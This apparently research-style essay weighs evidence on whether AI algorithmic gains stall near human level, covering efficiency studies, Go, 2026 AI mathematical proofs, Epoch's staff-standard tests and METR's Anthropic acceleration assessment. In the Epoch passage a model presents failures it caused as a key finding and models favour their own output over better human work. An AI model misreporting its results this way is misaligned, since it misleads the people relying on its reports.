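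This is an inference from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted only from 10¹⁶ operations upwards, and little of the AI research of that period involved predicting text. But it means that a careful researcher with little compute could have seen architecture make almost no difference even if large gains were available at larger scales. That experience is therefore weak evidence that the gains are small. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method might do worse than its rival at small scale but better at large scale, in which case only developers with a lot of compute would discover its advantage.

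Scale-dependence also makes it harder to separate the contributions of design and hardware. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from algorithms at perhaps 20-fold, which is less than Moore's law delivered in a decade. They extrapolate that the same published ideas gave a gain about 170 times as large at a 2023 training budget. Most of the gain from the Transformer required both the switch from LSTMs and the growth in compute after 2012.

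The size of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depends on which model's compute is held fixed, and either choice is valid. A Transformer can match an LSTM that used 1.3 × 10²² operations with about 1/350 as many. But the same curves imply that an LSTM would need several thousand times as many operations to match a Transformer that used 1.3 × 10²², because the LSTM improves more slowly as operations are added.

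The choice of baseline can make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same design, a Transformer with mixture of experts, with more compute every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

A long series of estimates against an old baseline may be a poor guide to how fast developers are now improving on their latest methods. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. At 63% a year, an unchanged design would appear to gain about 13% in three months but more than a hundredfold in ten years. The distortion affects estimates of returns to research, which depend on how much of the measured progress is new.

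### Data, training recipes and reasoning

In these studies, "algorithmic progress" means roughly everything except compute, so it covers more than cognitive architecture. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer changes the architecture on any definition. Better ways of adjusting the parameters or dividing the budget are part of the training recipe, which counts as architecture in the broad sense.

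Training data is mostly mental content rather than cognitive architecture. Gundlach and colleagues report that older web datasets usually differed in efficiency by no more than about threefold, although one newer dataset's creators claim a tenfold gain. Data may matter more now, since some researchers think it accounts for most of the recent progress in pretraining, and AI companies pay people large sums to write out solutions to difficult problems. To the extent that better data is driving progress, recent figures for algorithmic progress overstate what architecture contributes.

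However, the same studies leave out step-by-step reasoning, which is probably the largest change in how AI systems think since the Transformer. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that moving from ordinary to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But a reasoning model does much more calculation each time someone uses it.

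Epoch AI also reports that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If newer tests favour reasoning models, as Lewis suspects, the true difference may be smaller.

OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has since begun to fall about seven times as fast.

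Some of what reasoning models gained must be content, because developers train them on very large numbers of mathematics and programming problems. A model that practises thousands of proofs learns about proofs as well as about how to reason. Nobody has published a clean separation of the two gains. Researchers could separate them by training a model to reason in some subjects and measuring how much it improves in others it has never practised.

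### Anthropic's account of 2026

Kaplan made the strongest recent claim for algorithms in a reply to OpenAI on 4 December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress had been so fast in the past few years that it dominated the growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By that figure, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than five times as much compute, yet they are far more capable. If capability came mainly from hardware, we would expect a much bigger increase in compute. *My picture of the present in AI* had already attributed most of the progress to algorithms, and Kaplan's account suggests the same.

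机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the reply, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since the loss stayed about the same, better text prediction can't explain any of the improvement, which most likely came from reinforcement learning and, for the last model, longer reasoning.

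Anthropic had a reason to publish these facts, because it wants regulators to lower the threshold for AI laws from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, argued the same day that laws with the higher threshold will miss powerful models, because much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. This motive gives little reason to doubt the compute figure, since publishing it exposes Anthropic to more regulation and gives competitors useful information. The claim that algorithms dominated is harder to assess, because neither Kaplan nor McCandlish is reported to have divided the gains between architecture, data and reinforcement learning.

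The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. If a company runs thousands of experiments to find a way to train a strong model with little compute, the final run makes the gain seem to come from better design rather than more hardware, even though the experiments used most of the compute. Kaplan nevertheless thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

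## Whether gains run out above the human level

Most of the AI systems in the efficiency studies were far worse than people at their tasks, so their progress can't show whether gains stop near the human level. Testing Chollet's ceiling claim requires looking at tasks where machines have passed the best people, how far ahead they got, and why.

### Chess and Go

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human chess player has reached. The best programs score around 3600 on lists that rate computers against each other. The two scales match only roughly, but a 700-point gap corresponds to odds of more than 50 to 1.

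Gains in chess skill do run out, but well above the level of the best human players. In 2018 DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Either program would have easily beaten any human, yet they usually drew with each other, most likely because chess is a draw when both sides play well enough. Even a perfect player could not beat such opponents very often.

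Go had more room for gains above the human level. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. The company rated that version at 3,739. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat it 100–0 after three days of training, and its final version reached 5,185. At face value, that gap gives the final version odds of about 4,000 to 1 in a game against the one that beat Lee, though ratings from games between related programs may exaggerate the difference. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, wrote that perhaps no human had touched the edge of the truth of Go. If he was right, the best players were far from the ceiling and couldn't tell.

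DeepMind's tests also separate the effect of architecture from those of hardware and training data unusually well. The newer program played on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the version that beat Lee used 48, so extra hardware during play can't explain its lead. David Silver and his colleagues then trained several network designs on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition that lets signals skip over layers, added more than 600 rating points. Merging two networks into one that both proposed moves and judged positions added about 600 more. Together, the two changes multiplied the odds of winning by about 1,000 with no extra training data.

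Search mattered even more. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without looking ahead, so search added over 2,000 points. Search uses a lot of compute, but it is also a way of thinking, so crediting the gain wholly to hardware or wholly to architecture would be arbitrary.

The programs also practised far more than any person could. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. But in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program, using a trick that researchers had found by training another program to beat it. So a program far stronger than people still had room to improve.

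### The proofs of 2026

Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, which makes it an easy case for machines. Open problems in mathematics are harder to practise for, because nobody knows the answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several that specialists had failed to settle for decades.

Two of the results concern how fast computers can solve basic problems. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and theorists had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. They had made the same assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponents from 2 to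 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent would save less than 2% of the steps, even if each step took no more time than before. The result narrowly beat what had looked like a limit. It is a large intellectual advance with almost no direct practical output, as the conversion claim would predict. But theorists had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems could not be solved faster, and those arguments have now lost their support.

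The other result from that month was an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is about as hard as solving the problem exactly, which limits the gains available from better algorithms. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

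Suppose someone wants to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the unique games conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which very few theorists believe. In that case humans have already found the best possible guarantee, and a superintelligence could not improve on it. This is the strongest case for a ceiling, but the limit applies to the worst case, and a more capable mind might still do better on the networks people encounter in practice.

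In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so the first version was evidently much longer than it needed to be.

It is hard to tell from these results how far ahead of people the machines are. The age of a problem is a poor measure, because a problem can stay open for a century for lack of one idea. Developers also announce successes and seldom list the problems their systems failed to solve. The proofs do show that on some questions, better thinking, or more of it, could achieve a great deal that human thinking had not.

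Someone who agrees with Chollet could say that the systems won by reading everything and trying many approaches at once, not by thinking better than a mathematician. Nobody has published how much compute the proofs took. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. If so, hardware explains part of the result. But more chips would not have been enough with the designs of a few years earlier. GPT-4 could not have produced a Riemann proof in any practical time, however much compute it had. Anthropic's account of its 2026 models, which attributes most of the growth in capability to algorithms, also fits a large role for design and training.

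Machines may still be well behind people on Chollet's own measure, which is how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 60 years takes in about 440 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, over 20,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because people also learn from sight and touch. But it suggests that better architecture could bring a large gain even if no mind could learn more efficiently than ours, because a system that learned as efficiently as a person, from as much material as a language model, would be unlike any that exists.

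### Epoch's staff standard

The same models that proved famous theorems could not do the everyday work of a research organisation. Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff marked the results against the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Any of that work would have had to be redone if a person had handed it in.

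In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A proof checker would catch an equivalent mistake in a mathematician's proof, but nothing in this task would have revealed the model's error.

The November round had a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out what mattered. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a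 data centre.

None passed partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once models master it, the test will keep showing that they have mastered none. The scores are more informative than the number of passes, and if the two rounds are comparable, Claude's score rose by 17 points in under a month.

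None of this is evidence for or against a ceiling at the human level, because the models were below it. But large gains on these tasks are certainly possible, since human brains already do them well. The contrast with mathematics also suggests that machines pass people first on tasks where a computer can check the results. A computer can check a proof or score a game, so developers can let a system practise and reward it millions of times, but no such check exists for whether a research question is good.

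OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show a similar pattern on longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users.

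Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reads the same company's data as a warning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Both readings can be correct. An agent that succeeds a third of the time on increasingly hard tasks may still be slow to become reliable on easy ones, and a company needs reliable agents before it can stop checking their work.

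### Returns to research

Progress might continue above the human level but slow down, because, as Thorstad argues, ideas get harder to find. Forecasters measure this effect with r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling cumulative research makes software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient.

The value of r matters most if AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency would then let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose the first doubling of cumulative research takes a year. The second doubling takes twice as much work. If r is 1.5, there are 2.8 times as many researchers to do it, so it takes 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, there are only 1.4 times as many, so it takes 17 months.

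| Doubling of research | Time taken, r = 1.5 | Efficiency, r = 1.5 | Time taken, r = 0.5 | Efficiency, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 2.8 times | 12 months | 1.4 times |
| Second | 8.5 months | 8 times | 17 months | 2 times |
| Third | 6 months | 23 times | 24 months | 2.8 times |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 64 times | 34 months | 4 times |

When r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. In the example, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall before then. When r is below 1, progress slows but never stops. With r at 0.5, software would become 32 times as efficient after about 75 years. The formula has no ceiling in either case, and r describes only how quickly the gains arrive, not their total size.

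In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to find out which case is real. They collected estimates of how long it took to double the efficiency of training or running AI. The doubling time was about 15 months for image recognition, four to six months for translation, four months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models they settled on about six months, midway between a slower estimate for training and a faster one for running them. So r is above 1 if cumulative research effort takes longer than six months to double. They concluded that it probably does, using the number of human researchers as a measure of effort.

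Their survey also found that, across many kinds of algorithms, not only AI, close to half had seen essentially no improvement in efficiency on large problems for decades. Until October 2026, 3SUM would have looked like one of these. But a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year, so whether gains run out depends heavily on the problem.

The weak point in estimates of r is how they measure research effort. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the skip connections that Transformers took from computer vision, and counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses the universities. If effort outside the companies grew more slowly than effort inside them, leaving it out makes r look too low. Researchers also have only an average rate of software progress, so they have to assume the rate was steady.

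OpenAI's figures show how much the estimate of r depends on the method. From late 2022, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of research spending, effort doubled about 1.66 times a year and efficiency about 1.59 times. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 0.96. The data are too rough to distinguish 0.96 from 1.2, although the two imply opposite outcomes in the long run.

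Experiments would probably help more than further statistics of this kind. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover, or train old and new designs on the same data to see how much of the improvement came from the data. Running more copies of a system is also different from improving its thinking. A million copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that mostly produced rambling text, would have contributed nothing to AI research, while one system with better judgement might contribute as much as many ordinary ones. We can learn little about that kind of gain from r.

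Anthropic has a test that comes closer to the question, in which each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that by April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. These results show no sign of gains running out. But the test code presumably has far more room for improvement than the code that Anthropic's engineers have spent years tuning.

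### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips might have most of them waiting for results. That bottleneck could end rapid progress even if r is well above 1.

A common model sets research effort equal to K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of research labour. If K stays fixed, eight times as many AI researchers only double the effort. This reduces r in the feedback loop to a third of its value, so an r of 0.96 becomes 0.32. For progress to keep speeding up, r would have to be above 3 before this reduction.

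Forethought answers that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so effective compute (K) grows along with research labor (L). This works as long as small experiments reveal which ideas are good. Training time is a second obstacle, since each new generation may take months to train, but a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

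*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) suggests that the largest algorithmic gains depend on having more compute. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several well-known improvements on a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 times. Published estimates for improvements that need a lot of compute, above all the Transformer, are 10 to 50 times or more. Josephson estimates that these compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. One of them, multi-query attention, saves memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

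Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms kept improving at the same pace even as fewer companies could afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that experiments on hundreds of top chips are small only by the standards of the leading companies. But in 2017 Google's researchers trained their best Transformer in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, a modest amount of compute even then. They found the field's most valuable change of architecture without frontier compute, although its full value showed only at a much larger scale. Josephson also says that nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% figure comes from close to a single case.

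Export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to chips. It trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million, on faster chips, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. So a company short of compute can make large gains through design. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important methods also work best at scale, and DeepSeek could see from other companies' work that large models were worth building.

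### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence on whether progress is slowing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and had access to internal benchmark scores, compute records and surveys. They did not expect progress to have sped up much, because returns to research diminish and a marked acceleration would need remarkable growth in some input other than compute.

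Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI tools, mostly used by human researchers, with little fully autonomous work. If Anthropic is now going 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and describes the attribution as very uncertain.

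The speed-up estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

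All of this concerns well-specified tasks, the kind on which machines do best. The index only loosely tracks performance on other work. GPT-6.2 Astra ties with Claude Fable 5.2 on the index but scores 17 points lower on Epoch's own tasks. METR adds that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which would hide some of the growth.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others a road map. Software can improve twice as fast because research effort is growing twice as fast, with r unchanged, or because r has risen.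 Telling these apart requires figures for both research effort and algorithmic progress, neither of which is public.

The acceleration still counts against the view that AI is close to a limit, because progress near a limit should slow down as research effort grows. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, data or compute for experiments would block further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times. That is some evidence against Josephson's worry in the short run, but his argument and the model above are about a fixed supply of chips, and Anthropic's supply is growing.

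The acceleration does not settle how much room for improvement remains. If capability followed a symmetrical S-shaped curve over time, it would speed up only during the first half of the rise, so an acceleration would mean that at least as much gain lay ahead as behind. But rescaling the index can turn an acceleration into a steady climb, and a sudden supply of AI labour could produce a burst of speed even close to the limit. Twelve more months at the present pace would add about as much progress as two years at the earlier pace, and METR's evidence does not extend further than that.
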